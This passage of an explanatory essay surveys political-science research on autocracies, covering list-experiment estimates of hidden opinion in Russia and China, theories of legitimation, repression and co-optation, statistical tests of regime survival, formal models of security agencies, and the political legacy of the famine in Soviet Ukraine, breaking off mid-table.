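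Subtracting the placebo gap from Putin's gap gives a rough estimate of how much of his is due to lying. For June 2022, the result is 7 points when the control items are politicians and −2 points when they are everyday statements, such as being satisfied with one's income. Each figure has a margin of error of more than 10 points, so the results are consistent with no lying and also with a fair amount. The subtraction assumes that the lists undercount support equally for every name. Frye and colleagues concede that this may not be true, in which case the lists can't establish how popular anyone is. They think Putin is roughly as popular as the polls suggest, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

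List experiments are more informative about changes in support than about its level. Between June 2021 and June 2022, Putin's direct approval rose by 15 points, and the list estimate rose by about as much. If the lists undercounted support equally in both years, actual support rose after the invasion. Growing fear alone would have raised direct approval without changing the list estimate.

Levada's polls still found strong approval of the war in Ukraine more than a year after the invasion, according to The Bell's interview with Kuran, *'What civil society can do is limited'*. The Russian authorities have labeled Levada a "foreign agent".

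### How much do Chinese respondents hide?

Direct surveys in China regularly find that about 90 percent of people support the Communist Party. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) used list experiments to test four common measures of regime support in an online survey of Chinese citizens, and found that direct answers overstated support by 16 to 22 points. *Making the List*, a later study by Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang, gives a figure of 25 points for the article that Robinson and Tannenberg published the next year.

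Two further online surveys, in June and November 2020, found a larger gap. Each had about 2,000 respondents and used quotas to match the 2010 census on age, gender, income and province. When the June survey asked directly, 94 percent supported Xi Jinping's leadership and 86 percent thought China's system of government was the best for the country. The list estimates of support were 65 to 70 percent for Xi and just over 50 percent for the system. Across the questions, direct answers overstated support by between 25 and 29 points.

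Of the survey respondents who said they would not protest against the government, only 8 percent gave fear as the reason when asked directly. On the list, nearly 40 percent of respondents agreed that fear of repression kept them from protesting.

The researchers who ran these surveys regard 50 to 70 percent as the upper limit of support for the party, because people who worry about online surveillance may be cautious even with a list. But if Chinese respondents undercount long lists, as the placebo results suggest Russians do, true support is higher than the list estimate. The Russian gaps for Castro and Brezhnev were nearly as large as the Chinese gap for Xi, so undercounting could account for most of the Chinese gap. Testing this would require giving a placebo list to the same Chinese respondents.

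The protest question is stronger evidence of hidden fear, because undercounting should lower a list estimate, and this one was higher than the direct estimate. But the direct question made people choose between fear and support for government policy as their reason for not protesting, while someone who felt both could agree with the statement on the list. That difference could explain part of the rise from 8 to nearly 40 percent.

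Careless answers could also explain part of the pattern. If some respondents pick a number at random, list estimates drift toward 50 percent. But roughly six in ten respondents would have to answer at random to lower measured support for Xi from 94 percent to about 67 percent, and excluding inattentive respondents barely changed the results. Random answers also can't explain the Russian results, where the estimates for Castro and Brezhnev fell well below 50 percent.

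Other studies in China found less overstatement. Nicholson and Huang estimated that people overstate their trust in local and central government by 5 to 14 points. Wenfang Tang found no overstatement using list experiments in the Chinese part of the World Values Survey. Estimates for China therefore range from zero to nearly 30 points, and differences in questions and methods probably explain much of that range.

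### Faults of the method and what researchers do about them

A list protects respondents only if the count doesn't reveal their answer on the sensitive item, as it does when someone supports everyone on the list or no one. To prevent this, researchers choose control items that few people would all accept or all reject, and they check by asking some respondents about each item separately. Items that outsiders can verify, such as attending a sports match every week, also weaken the protection, and Tang's lists were criticized for this. Interviewers have also reported people counting off items on their fingers.

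The way a survey reaches people may also affect their answers. Frye and colleagues moved from paper questionnaires to tablets between 2015 and 2020 and can't rule out that this affected the answers. Another team, using online samples in Russia, found a list that overstated support for Putin. A double list experiment gives more precise estimates because each half of the sample sees the sensitive item on a different list, so everyone contributes to the estimate. In March 2021, this design showed a gap between direct and list answers on Putin that was 12 points larger than in March 2015, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

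Frye and colleagues recommend including a placebo in every list experiment on a politician's popularity, because without one, a gap between direct and list answers could come from fear, undercounting or both. The same caution applies to earlier findings, including a 2020 meta-analysis by Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor. It put the average overstatement of support for authoritarian regimes at 14 points, smaller than several of the Russian placebo gaps.

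Some researchers look instead at which questions people refuse to answer. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) compared how often people in autocracies and democracies skip questions about their regime. In many autocracies, people skip these questions no more often than people in democracies do, which suggests that the questions may not be very sensitive there and casts doubt on the idea that most people are faking support. Self-censorship is higher in regimes that don't hold competitive elections for the top office. This measure can miss frightened people, because refusing to answer can itself look disloyal and they may find it safer to lie.

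The two approaches also give different answers about who hides their views in China. The study of skipped questions points to older people, women, people outside the party and those with lower or middle incomes. Robinson and Tannenberg's lists point to wealthy people, city dwellers, women and the young. Only women appear in both sets, so it is risky to adjust a national poll for the groups most likely to lie.

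Experiments can also vary how much fear respondents feel. Karpa (2026) finds that even subtle cues of digital surveillance make people less willing to express political opinions, and argues that this self-censorship can make surveys in autocracies overestimate politically desirable attitudes. This is good evidence that fear changes answers, but it doesn't show how many people in an ordinary poll are already holding back.

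### What regimes claim

Reliable surveys are rare in the most closed countries and don't exist for most of the past. Researchers comparing many regimes over long periods therefore often measure what rulers say about their right to rule. El-Menshawy explains in *Why autocrats' strategies of legitimation are worth studying* that V-Dem, which had about 3,000 country experts in 2018, codes four kinds of claim. A regime can appeal to an ideology, to the leader's personal qualities, to its laws and procedures, or to its performance.

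These codings can show how a regime's message changes. In El-Menshawy's example, Meles Zenawi justified his rule in Ethiopia by promising a "development state" that would end poverty, and he commissioned a giant dam on the Nile as its symbol. The current prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, took over the project and combined it with his own message of unity and a cult of personality.

But the dam and the speeches are evidence only of legitimation. Expert coding of Abiy's claims does not show whether Ethiopians believe he has a right to rule. Rulers may even make their claims more loudly because belief is fading, so two regimes could have identical scores although the public believes one and only tolerates the other. A finding that regimes with strong ideological claims last longer would show that belief prolongs rule only if separate evidence showed that people accepted those claims.

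## Do regimes that people accept last longer than regimes they only fear?

Since the Second World War, autocracies that based their right to rule on communism or on a royal line have outlasted most others. People may have obeyed because they believed those claims. But party officials and princes also had a great deal to lose if the regime fell, which could have kept them loyal even if they didn't believe. Political scientists disagree about whether belief helps explain these regimes' survival at all.

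### Gerschewski's three pillars

In Gerschewski's theory, ordinary citizens may rise up against an autocracy, opponents may organize against it, and its own insiders may split. Legitimation gives citizens a reason to support the regime or at least put up with it, repression frightens opponents, and co-optation rewards insiders for staying loyal.

Rulers need time to build these pillars and usually do so with money and power. Gerschewski compares such a regime to a plate spinner who has to keep every plate moving. If the money runs out, propaganda, policing and patronage weaken together.

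Sometimes a pillar starts to strengthen itself. Gerschewski likens belief to a telephone network, in which each new user adds more possible calls than the last. Each new believer makes the next person easier to persuade. His example is Juche, North Korea's official ideology, which spread quickly after its first public mention in 1955. But the government also built prison camps across the country at the end of that decade, so it is hard to tell how much of the spread came from belief.

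Legitimation, repression and co-optation can also strengthen each other. Giving a popular general a good post deprives the opposition of a possible leader, so the regime needs less repression. A regime with public support can also win over insiders with smaller rewards. Gerschewski considers the link between legitimation and repression the weakest, because using force can erode the support that made force unnecessary.

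Gerschewski therefore expects only some combinations to be stable, and he proposes two. An over-politicized regime mobilizes people behind an ideology, ties insiders to a ruling party and uses both open violence and quieter pressure. A de-politicized regime wants its citizens to stay out of politics. It offers growth and order, rewards insiders through patronage and keeps its repression mostly out of sight, using surveillance, harassment or the denial of jobs.

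East Germany is one of Gerschewski's examples. Its middle class, which cared more about family and colleagues than about politics, accepted the regime for years. In the 1970s the government came under pressure to deliver results in place of utopian promises, and it failed to do so. People saw a growing gap between what the regime claimed and how they lived. This explains their disillusionment, but that built up over more than a decade, and the regime fell within weeks, while neighboring regimes were also falling.

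Gerschewski concedes that such cases are illustrations and that systematic evidence was still missing in 2013. The case for including legitimation rested partly on an assumption, taken from Rousseau, that even the strongest ruler must turn strength into right to stay master. That assumption may be true, but it has to be tested.

### Belief among the rulers' own staff

A government can survive a public that doesn't believe in it if the police and officials still carry out orders. Kailitz and Stockemer (2017), in *Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types*, therefore look first at the ruling elite. They argue that buying loyalty and using force are both risky, because insiders and soldiers can use the money and guns they are given against the ruler. A regime needs insiders who want it to survive even in a crisis, when the ruler may have little to give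 them.

In their theory, a justification for rule produces such insiders when it also defines who belongs to the elite. A king claims to rule by descent, however well or badly he governs, and descent also gives nobles their privileges. Nobles may fight over the throne but have no reason to abolish it. Communist parties trained and purged their officials until those who remained at least acted like believers. Insiders in a personalist regime have no such protection, since the ruler can throw any of them out, and they look for an alternative when the rewards stop.

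Kailitz and Stockemer think military regimes are weak for another reason. Officers usually justify their rule as a response to an emergency, so they lose that justification when the emergency ends. Some juntas, such as those in Turkey, handed power back as they had promised. A military regime can therefore end while its leaders are still united.

This explains well why some elites stick together, but it doesn't require them to believe anything. Kailitz and Stockemer acknowledge that officials who had grown cynical about communism could still defend a system that gave them careers and let them pass their status on to their children. Believers and careerists should behave the same way as long as the regime protects its insiders. But if insiders can expect to keep their position, or at least their safety, under a new government, a careerist might welcome the change while a believer would still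 resist it.

Kailitz and Stockemer also report that popular pressure, more than elite revolt, brought down most of the communist regimes and ruling monarchies that fell. If so, a loyal staff protects a regime mainly from threats from within, and the beliefs of the wider public still matter.

### Przeworski's missing alternative

Adam Przeworski's *Democracy and the Market* (1991), which Gerschewski calls the most influential critique of legitimacy as an explanation, argues that a regime can survive without legitimacy. People who despise their government can do little about it alone. The danger to the government comes from an organized alternative that they prefer, such as a party or movement they could join, and they go on obeying until one exists. An earlier working paper of his, *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, likewise separates the disintegration of an authoritarian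 regime from the emergence of democratic institutions, so a regime can decay before anything is ready to replace it.

This explains how unpopular governments last for decades, which is a problem for the view that regimes survive only if people believe they are legitimate. It also fits Kuran's threshold model, in which angry people stay quiet because nobody wants to protest first. An organization can solve that problem by showing each person how many others would join.

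But rulers ban parties, jail organizers and hire potential rivals, so the lack of an alternative may itself result from repression and co-optation. Belief can also affect which alternative people prefer, since someone who thinks the king has a right to the throne is less likely to support a republic. In that case legitimacy is part of Przeworski's explanation.

The argument can also become circular, because whenever a regime falls, historians can call whoever replaced it the alternative. To avoid this, a researcher would have to count opposition organizations before the crisis and test whether the count predicts the regime's fall. The fall may still come years after an opposition forms. Poland had a mass opposition movement, Solidarity, from 1980, but its communist government imposed martial law and lasted until 1989.

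### Marquez's case against the word

Marquez (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, argues that when scholars say people obey a government because it is legitimate, they hide very different accounts of how obedience comes about, some of which contradict each other. He recommends that social scientists drop the word "legitimacy" and study the mechanisms directly.

People who all appear to accept a regime can react differently when it stops enforcing its rules. Suppose the authorities stopped checking for the slogan that Havel's greengrocer displays in his shop window. A grocer who believed the slogan would leave it up, and one who was afraid would take it down. One who displayed it out of habit might leave it there for months, while one who copied his neighbors would wait to see what they did.

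The objection is a fairly serious problem for the theories above. Gerschewski counts mere toleration as a success for legitimation, and Kailitz and Stockemer count loyalty that comes from self-interest. Either theory can therefore be right about which regimes last even if nobody believes in those regimes.

The best reply is to define legitimacy narrowly, as belief in a right to rule. That makes it one mechanism among several, a view Marquez could accept. The remaining question is whether this belief makes regimes last longer after accounting for fear, habit and self-interest.

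### Do communist regimes and monarchies last longer?

Kailitz and Stockemer tested their theory on autocracies between 1946 and 2009. They sorted the regimes into six types and treated each type as a proxy for how the regime justified its rule. Using a logit model on 3,931 country-years, they estimated the chance that a regime would break down in a given year, adjusting for income, growth, natural resources, ethnic divisions and decade. Another version of the model also controlled for co-optation, measured on a three-step scale of whether the country had a legislature and whether it was elected, and for repression, measured on a five-step scale of state terror.

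| Regime type | Average duration | Yearly chance of breakdown, main model | With co-optation and repression added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | 21.6 years | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Communist | 20.3 years | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Personalist | 12.5 years | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| Electoral (unfair multiparty elections) | 11.1 years | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Other one-party | 8.4 years | 13.6% | 10.0% |
| Military | 8.4 years | 26.7% | 4.1% |

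The main model estimates a regime's yearly chance of ending in a hypothetical, typical 1990s country that doesn't depend on natural resources, so its estimates aren't comparable with the average rates from Geddes and colleagues. At the model's rates, a communist regime would have about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, compared with about 23 percent for a non-communist one-party regime.

After controlling for legislatures and repression, communist regimes remain much safer than other one-party regimes, which supports the theory. But personalist and military regimes now look nearly as safe as communist ones, and the gap between monarchies and personalist regimes shrinks from about ten percentage points to one. The repression data start in the 1970s, which cuts the sample to 2,197 country-years. Either differences in legislatures and repression explain much of the original gap, or the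 gap was smaller in that period.

Kailitz and Stockemer estimate that each step up the legislature scale goes with about 56 percent lower odds of breakdown. This supports Gerschewski's view of co-optation as a pillar of regime stability, although they read the added results as a sign that co-optation shortens a regime's life.

The classification may also exaggerate the advantage of communist parties over other parties. Kailitz and Stockemer date Kenya's one-party regime from 1982 to 1991, when the country allowed other parties. The same president and party then won multiparty elections and stayed in power until 2002. Geddes and colleagues would count this as one regime, as long as the same group kept control. Counting such changes as failures overstates how often ruling parties lose power.

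The larger limitation, which Kailitz and Stockemer acknowledge, is that they did not examine whether these justifications convinced the elite or the public. They found that regimes making certain claims lasted longer. That fits their theory, but it also fits the view that these regimes lasted because insiders defended their privileges.

### Testing the pillars on elections

Hans Lueders and Aurel Croissant tested the three pillars in 2014 using elections that autocracies held between 1990 and 2009. Their data cover both hegemonic autocracies and competitive ones, where the opposition has a real chance despite unfair rules. They found that the pillars explained little about survival in competitive autocracies, according to Schneider and Maerz's *Legitimation, cooptation, and repression and the survival of electoral autocracies* (2017).

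Steffen Kailitz and Dag Tanneberg published a critique of the study in 2015, and Lueders and Croissant replied the same year. The critics objected, among other things, that one of the study's measures merely reflected the definition of an electoral autocracy. That is a serious fault because a feature that every regime in a sample has by definition can't explain why some fall and others survive.

Schneider and Maerz then reanalyzed the same data. They suspected that Lueders and Croissant had found little because their analysis looked at the effect of each pillar separately. To see how that could happen, suppose there are 400 regimes, 100 in each box of the table, which gives the number that survive.

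| | Open violence | Quiet repression |
|---|---|---|
| Rules by ideology | 90 | 50 |
| Rules by performance | 50 | 90 |

Of the 200 regimes that rule by ideology, 140 survive, as do 140 of the 200 that rule by performance. The type of repression also makes no difference on average. The right pairing of rule and repression raises the survival rate from 50 to 90 percent, but someone who looked at each factor separately would conclude that neither matters.

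Schneider and Maerz looked for such pairings using fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis. In this method, the researcher scores each case from 0 to 1 by how far it belongs to a set, such as regimes with strong diffuse support, and then checks which combinations of sets almost always occur with the outcome. Several combinations can lead to survival, and a factor can matter in one but not in others. The researcher analyzes survival and failure separately, because the reasons for one need not be the reverse of the reasons for the other.

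One study tested Gerschewski's claim that three pillars, legitimation, repression and co-optation, work together to keep regimes in power. It found that no single pillar mattered by itself, but that two combinations, labeled rigid and adaptive, were associated with survival, which supports his claim. The main difference between the two was how the regimes legitimated their rule. The pillars explained poorly why incumbents lost, regardless of how many cases a combination needed to count.

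Both studies also measure whether incumbents lost an election, which is narrower than whether the regime survived. Schneider and Maerz note that the data include defeats in Iran in 1997, 1998 and 2004, which mark the rise and end of Mohammad Khatami's reformist government. The Islamic Republic survived all three.

Incumbents avoided defeat in 126 of the elections and lost far fewer, so defeat is hard to explain with any method. Schneider and Maerz also reused the original measures, including the one Kailitz and Tanneberg had criticized, to test the theory on the same data. Their results therefore show what the method can find in this data set, and any errors in the measures carry over into them.

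### Tests on whole regimes

*The Many Faces of Authoritarian Persistence* (Maerz 2018) applied the same method to 62 autocracies between 1991 and 2010, some of which survived and some of which did not. It replaced the three pillars with a "hexagon of authoritarian persistence", which allows for regimes using several strategies at once and surviving in different ways. It found five combinations of strategies associated with survival and labeled them hegemonic, performance-dependent, rigid, overcompensating and adaptive.

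If five combinations can keep an autocracy in power, probably not all of them require strong popular belief. The label "performance-dependent" suggests support that depends on results. But a theory that allows more combinations can more easily fit whatever happened.

Gerschewski later argued in *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule* that every autocracy needs all three pillars to survive, but that they work together in either an over-politicized or a de-politicized way. Over-politicized regimes mobilize people by exaggerating the difference between friends and enemies. The book's empirical chapter, *A Systematic Test* (2023), tested the theory on 45 autocratic regime episodes in East Asia since the Second World War and found support for both ways.

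The chapter also identifies soft repression, the quieter kind, as the most important condition. It does not guarantee survival by itself, but it is an essential part of combinations that do. Legitimation still matters in this theory as part of a combination. But the result gives little support to the stronger claim that legitimation matters most, even though the test was by the scholar who did most to bring legitimation back into the field.

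The test also isn't fully independent of the theory, because Gerschewski's 2013 article had already drawn on North Korea and China. A theory built partly on East Asian cases should fit East Asia fairly well. Autocracies in Africa or Latin America would provide a harder test.

### Performance, ideology and tradition

Researchers disagree about which kind of support lasts. Gerschewski argues that autocracies depend on performance more than scholars often assume, because no government can keep people committed to a utopia forever. Even North Korea, which is losing its monopoly on information, increasingly justifies its rule by its nuclear program. Kailitz and Stockemer expect claims to legitimacy to last longest when they do not depend on results.

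Performance is easier to measure, and researchers often use economic growth as the measure. Djuve and colleagues found that slow growth predicts breakdown. Kailitz and Stockemer found an effect in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Growth also pays for police and patronage, so a recession could weaken a regime that nobody had thought legitimate. Even a clear effect would therefore be weak evidence about belief.

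The best evidence that ideology helps regimes survive is that communist regimes tended to last longer than other one-party regimes, even with the added statistical controls. But the Soviet case suggests that this protection depends on keeping the public from judging the ideology. Kailitz and Stockemer cite the political scientist Graeme Gill, who argues that in the Soviet Union's last years the public judged the regime's claims as never before, which made those claims vaguer and weaker. By then the Soviet public could compare the promises with the results, much as East Germans had.

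Religion is nearly absent from the test. Kailitz and Stockemer left out the only two Islamist regimes in their period, Afghanistan from 1997 to 2000 and Iran from 1982 to 2009. Afghanistan's lasted only a few years and Iran's was still in power when the data ended, so including them would probably not have settled much. The study's only evidence on religious claims comes from monarchs who say that God gave them the right to rule.

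Regimes that base their legitimacy on tradition have the longest record, but a new ruler can't simply adopt a tradition. Kailitz and Stockemer think founding a new ruling monarchy or communist regime is hardly possible today. The data also include only monarchies that had survived until 1946.

### Other explanations for the same results

Survival may produce acceptance. A regime that lasts 50 years has run the schools for two generations, and most of its citizens have never known another government. They may come to regard it as normal or even rightful because it has lasted. Studies that compare old regimes with young ones would then find more acceptance in the old ones, even if acceptance had done nothing to keep them in power.

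The early stages of a regime's collapse can also reduce support for it. Strikes and unrest slow the economy, so a regime that is already collapsing scores badly on performance. Measuring performance a year earlier only partly solves this, as it does for partial democracy.

Revolution could also explain why ideological regimes last. Communist parties that won power in a revolution came out of the fighting with a shared enemy and a disciplined organization, as well as an ideology. Kailitz and Stockemer accept that this struggle unites the elite at first, but argue that the privileges of office hold it together later. The record is mixed. China and Cuba, which had their own revolutions, have kept their communist regimes, while the regimes that the Soviet Union imposed on Poland, Hungary and East Germany fell in 1989 and 1990. But communists also won power largely by themselves in Russia and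 Yugoslavia, and those regimes collapsed soon after the imposed ones did. Kailitz and Stockemer's sample leaves out East Germany for lack of data.

This is harder to sort out because surveys and official claims are both weak evidence of belief. Gerschewski also suggests counting protests or asking country experts, but people protest less where protest is dangerous.

There are also too few regimes for the number of possible explanations. If researchers split each pillar into the two forms that Gerschewski describes (diffuse and specific support, hard and soft repression, formal and informal co-optation), they get six factors and 64 possible combinations. Maerz's study has only 62 regimes, so some combinations must have no cases, and a single regime can determine whether another combination appears to work.

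Regimes that fall together add even less evidence about legitimacy. The loss of Soviet support may have set off most of the communist collapses around 1990, so a regression that counts them as separate events overstates the evidence they provide.

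## Does repression lengthen a regime's life?

The longest-lasting autocracies are not the most repressive. According to Møller and Skaaning, the only firm expectation in the literature about regime type and repression is that single-party autocracies repress less than other kinds. They cite Christian Davenport's analysis of 1976 to 1996, in which single-party governments were the least likely to restrict civil liberties or violate people's physical safety. Party regimes also last much longer than military or personalist ones in the data from Geddes and colleagues.

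A simple comparison of regimes makes repression look useless even if it keeps some rulers in power for years longer, because danger to a regime can itself cause repression. A party that faces little opposition has few people to arrest, while a ruler who is about to fall may arrest thousands.

### Restrictions and violence

Researchers distinguish two kinds of repression. Restrictions on civil liberties, such as censorship and bans on meetings, make it harder for opponents to find each other and organize. Violence against people, which many studies call political terror, includes killing, torture and political imprisonment.

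In *Repression, Political Threats, and Survival under Autocracy*, Escriba-Folch estimated how violence and restrictions on civil liberties each affect how long authoritarian rulers stay in office and how they leave it. He measured violence with two human rights indexes, the Political Terror Scale and the Physical Integrity Rights Index, and restrictions with Freedom House's civil liberties score.

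Rulers repress more when they are in danger, and repression also affects how much danger they are in, so Escriba-Folch used a two-stage method. Researchers using such a method generally predict each country's repression from other conditions, then use the predicted level to estimate the effect on survival. The prediction should leave out repression that was a reaction to threats to the ruler. The method works only if those other conditions affect survival through repression alone.

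| | Regular, nonviolent exits | Violent or irregular exits |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of political violence | Makes them less likely | No significant effect |
| Effect of restrictions | Make them less likely | Make them less likely |
| How rulers respond to a higher risk | More violence | More restrictions |

Overall, repression helped rulers survive. Escriba-Folch calls it curious that violence failed to prevent violent exits. Perhaps people who plan a coup or an uprising have already accepted that they may die. Restrictions can stop them earlier, before they know how many others would join.

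These results are about rulers, and a ruler can leave through a regular exit without the regime ending. Violence that prevents only regular exits may therefore keep one person in office without prolonging the regime. Restrictions also reduce irregular exits, which are more likely to bring down the regime, so they are more likely than violence to prolong it.

Tanneberg is more skeptical. *The Politics of Repression Under Authoritarian Rule*, his book on the period since the Second World War, concludes that repression has little influence on the outcomes of authoritarian politics. The chapter *Does Repression Prevent Successful Campaigns?* starts from the idea that restrictions and violence might make up for each other's weaknesses. Restrictions reduce coordinated protest but cannot eliminate it, while violence makes dissent very risky but often backfires. The book finds that the two complement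 each other only as long as they preempt the opposition.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Tanneberg looks at outcomes such as whether repression stops mass campaigns or provokes coups, while Escriba-Folch looks at how long the ruler stays in office. Both find that restrictions and violence have different effects. Tanneberg's point about timing also fits Gerschewski's East Asian result, in which the quieter kind of repression was the most important condition for survival.

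Zhukov (2023) finds that once an armed rebellion has begun, state violence increases rebellion at low and moderate levels but reduces it at extreme ones. Past some threshold the rebels can no longer recruit, and the rebellion unravels even if the government goes on killing innocent people. Evidence from Chechnya and from conflicts in 71 countries supports this, although the threshold varies from place to place. Many governments are unwilling or unable to kill on that scale.

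### What a frightened public hides from its ruler

Repression also deprives the ruler of information. In 1998 the economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma" in which repression makes people hide their discontent, and the ruler is less secure because he cannot see it.

In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) model this problem formally. If a regime is repressive enough, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows how popular the ruler is. The ruler can then mobilize the security forces, possibly against no threat, or hold them back and risk leaving a real threat unopposed. Elections with limited competition ease the problem because they reveal discontent in a controlled way. Whether a ruler who holds them will want more or less repression depends on how easy it is to build the security apparatus.

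Hidden discontent can also make protests more dangerous to the regime when they occur. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, describe a model by Kricheli and colleagues in which repression makes protest rarer but more effective. People who march when they expect the police to shoot must oppose the regime strongly, and onlookers learn this. They would learn less from a march of the same size in a mild autocracy.

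If that is right, a very repressive regime may have many quiet years and then fall quickly. Those quiet years would be weak evidence about its risk in the next year, and a constant failure rate estimated from them would be too low.

### The soldier's bargain

Rulers need other people to carry out repression. In most dictatorships the police and specialized security agencies handle everyday repression, but they have too few people and too little equipment to stop a crowd of several tens of thousands. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, therefore calls soldiers the repressive agent of last resort.

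Economists use the term moral hazard for the temptation to misuse a position when someone else bears the consequences. Rulers face this problem with their armies, because soldiers can also use the weapons, money and privileges that let them defeat the opposition against the ruler. Keeping the army weak reduces that danger but leaves the ruler exposed to the public.

Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, argues that the outcome depends on how large a threat the regime faces from mass, organized and potentially violent opposition. There are three possibilities:

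- When the threat is small, the ruler does not need the army for repression and can keep control of it. Tunisia's presidents kept their army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. They used it against a strike in 1978 and against riots in 1984 and 2008, and each time the soldiers went straight back to barracks.
- When the threat is very large, the ruler has to give the army whatever it asks for. In Cuba in 1936, President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that expanded the army's role in rural education. Fulgencio Batista, the army chief of staff, asked Congress to impeach him, and Congress complied because it expected a coup otherwise.
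- In between, the two sides bargain. Soldiers threaten to intervene, and governments test whether they mean it. Neither side wants an open intervention, but either can push too far.

Military intervention should therefore be most likely at intermediate levels of threat, and Svolik's data on interventions in many countries support this. Weak armies have little to threaten with, and indispensable ones can usually get what they want without a coup. The danger is greatest where each side has some reason to think the other will back down.

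In 1998, Pakistan's elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, won a public confrontation with one army chief, who resigned. A year later, Sharif was less popular, and when he tried to dismiss the next chief, Pervez Musharraf, the army overthrew his government. The case shows how a government can misjudge the army's resolve, although Sharif did not depend on the army the way a dictator does.

Rulers often inherit a powerful army, as Hosni Mubarak did in Egypt and Bashar al-Assad did in Syria, and an army with privileges will try to keep them. The amount of force available to a regime therefore depends partly on the threats its predecessors faced.

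### Why corruption can be worse than ambition

The secret police can also exploit their position without trying to take power. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) compares two temptations they face. The first, which the paper calls politics, is to use their influence to take a larger share of the ruler's gains from power. The second, corruption, is to enrich themselves in ways that do not reduce those gains, for example by taking bribes from businesses.

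In their model, both the ruler and the agents are better off when only politics is possible, and the ruler is more likely to survive, even though one might expect a ruler to fear politics more.

In the model, a ruler has one unit of resources, gives part of it to a security agency as a budget, and promises the agency a share of the rest. The agency decides how much of the budget to spend on protecting the regime and diverts what is left. The amount it spends on protection equals the regime's chance of survival, so spending a third of a unit gives a one-in-three chance. Neither side gets anything if the regime falls.

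The table gives the results for two cases, one where only politics is possible and one where corruption is also possible and the agency gets the full value of whatever it steals.

| | Politics only | Corruption also possible |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's budget | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Agency's promised share of the rest | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Regime's chance of survival | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Ruler's expected gain | 4/27 (about 0.15) | 1/8 (about 0.13) |
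| Agency's expected gain | 2/27 (about 0.07) | 1/16 (about 0.06) |

In both columns the ruler promises just enough to make diverting resources unprofitable, so the agency spends its whole budget on protection. But a promise is less effective when corruption is possible. Under politics, the agency stops diverting once its promised share matches its budget as a fraction, so a one-third share is enough for a budget of one-third.

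Under corruption, the agency compares its budget with the value of the promised share. If the budget is one-third of the resources, two-thirds remain, and a third of that is only two-ninths. To match the budget, the ruler would have to promise half of the remainder. The ruler does better to cut the budget to a quarter instead and accept a greater risk of falling.

Corruption has this effect only if it is profitable enough. Dragu and Przeworski show that the chance of survival stays at one-third when the agency can get no more than two-thirds of the value of what it diverts.

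The fractions come from the model's simple assumptions and do not estimate the risk of any real regime. The useful result is that a ruler who wants to enjoy power as well as keep it may knowingly buy too little protection, and that a corrupt agency makes protection more expensive.

### Large security forces that do not work

Researchers often measure a regime's capacity for repression by its security spending or the number of security staff it employs. Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*, argue that these measures can be misleading. In their model, the ruler can neither observe nor punish theft by the security agency, which keeps some of what it steals even if the regime falls, perhaps because the money is abroad.

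The simplest version of their formulas assumes a fully competent agency and one unit of wealth. If the agency would lose everything it stole when the regime fell, the ruler gives it half the wealth, and it spends half of that on protection. The regime then has a 25 percent chance of survival. If the agency would lose only two-thirds of what it stole, the ruler raises the budget to three-quarters of the wealth to compensate, but spending on protection falls to an eighth of the wealth. Someone comparing budgets would conclude that the second regime was 50 percent stronger, although its chance of survival is half that of the first.

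Dragu and Gieczewski blame pervasive corruption for the Russian army's performance in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which was far worse than experts expected despite the army's large budget. They also cite the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which grew substantially in the 1980s and became the largest secret police in the world relative to population. On October 8, 1989, the day before one of the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, the country's leader, Erich Honecker, and the Stasi's minister, Erich Mielke, ordered the Stasi to arrest and detain many people, but its local offices ignored the order.

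At least once, East Germany's rulers ordered mass arrests that their agents did not carry out, so the regime's peaceful end was not simply the rulers' decision to spare the crowds. It is less clear that corruption was the reason the agents did not act. Local officers may have thought that the regime was finished and that they would soon have to answer for the arrests. That would also be an agency problem, but audits and better pay could not have fixed it.

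Fear can make a regime's own agents more obedient, but it may also make them take less initiative. In *Fighting for Tyranny*, Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2023) used more than 100 million Red Army personnel records from the Second World War to compare soldiers from places with more and less prewar repression. Soldiers from more repressed places were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to shirk, but they received fewer decorations for personal bravery. An army of such soldiers would probably fire on a crowd when told to, but it might cope badly if its orders stopped coming.

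### The legacy of the famine in Ukraine

In Soviet Ukraine, the effects of mass violence outlasted the ruler who ordered it. Between 1930 and 1932 the harvest fell by 30 to 35 percent, and many collective farms could not deliver the grain that Moscow demanded. Officials punished them by sending agents door to door to confiscate food, livestock and seeds, and new residence rules kept hungry villagers from looking for food elsewhere. More than three million people, about a tenth of the population, died.

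Historians disagree about whether Stalin intended the famine in Ukraine. Rozenas and Zhukov (2019), in *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*, argue that his intent mattered less for later politics than the fact that survivors blamed the state. They compared 386 districts to see whether those with more famine deaths later behaved more or less loyally toward Moscow.

Comparing districts by famine deaths would not be enough, since officials may have treated hostile districts more harshly, and those districts would probably have stayed hostile anyway. Rozenas and Zhukov therefore used natural causes of the famine, which officials did not choose, to isolate differences in deaths unrelated to earlier loyalty. They also adjusted for each district's ethnic makeup, urban population, main crop, forests and industry. The results could still be wrong if the same natural conditions affected politics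 in some other way, such as through a lasting effect on the local economy.

| Period | Moscow's power to punish | Measure of opposition | Districts with more famine deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–1944 | Uncertain, under German occupation | Scarcity of pro-Soviet partisan camps | More opposed |
| 1946–1958 | Strong | Votes against the only candidate | Less opposed |
| 1987–1991 | Weak or inconsistent | Demonstrations against Soviet institutions or for independence | More opposed |
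| 2002–2014 | Weak | Votes against pro-Russian parties and candidates | More opposed |

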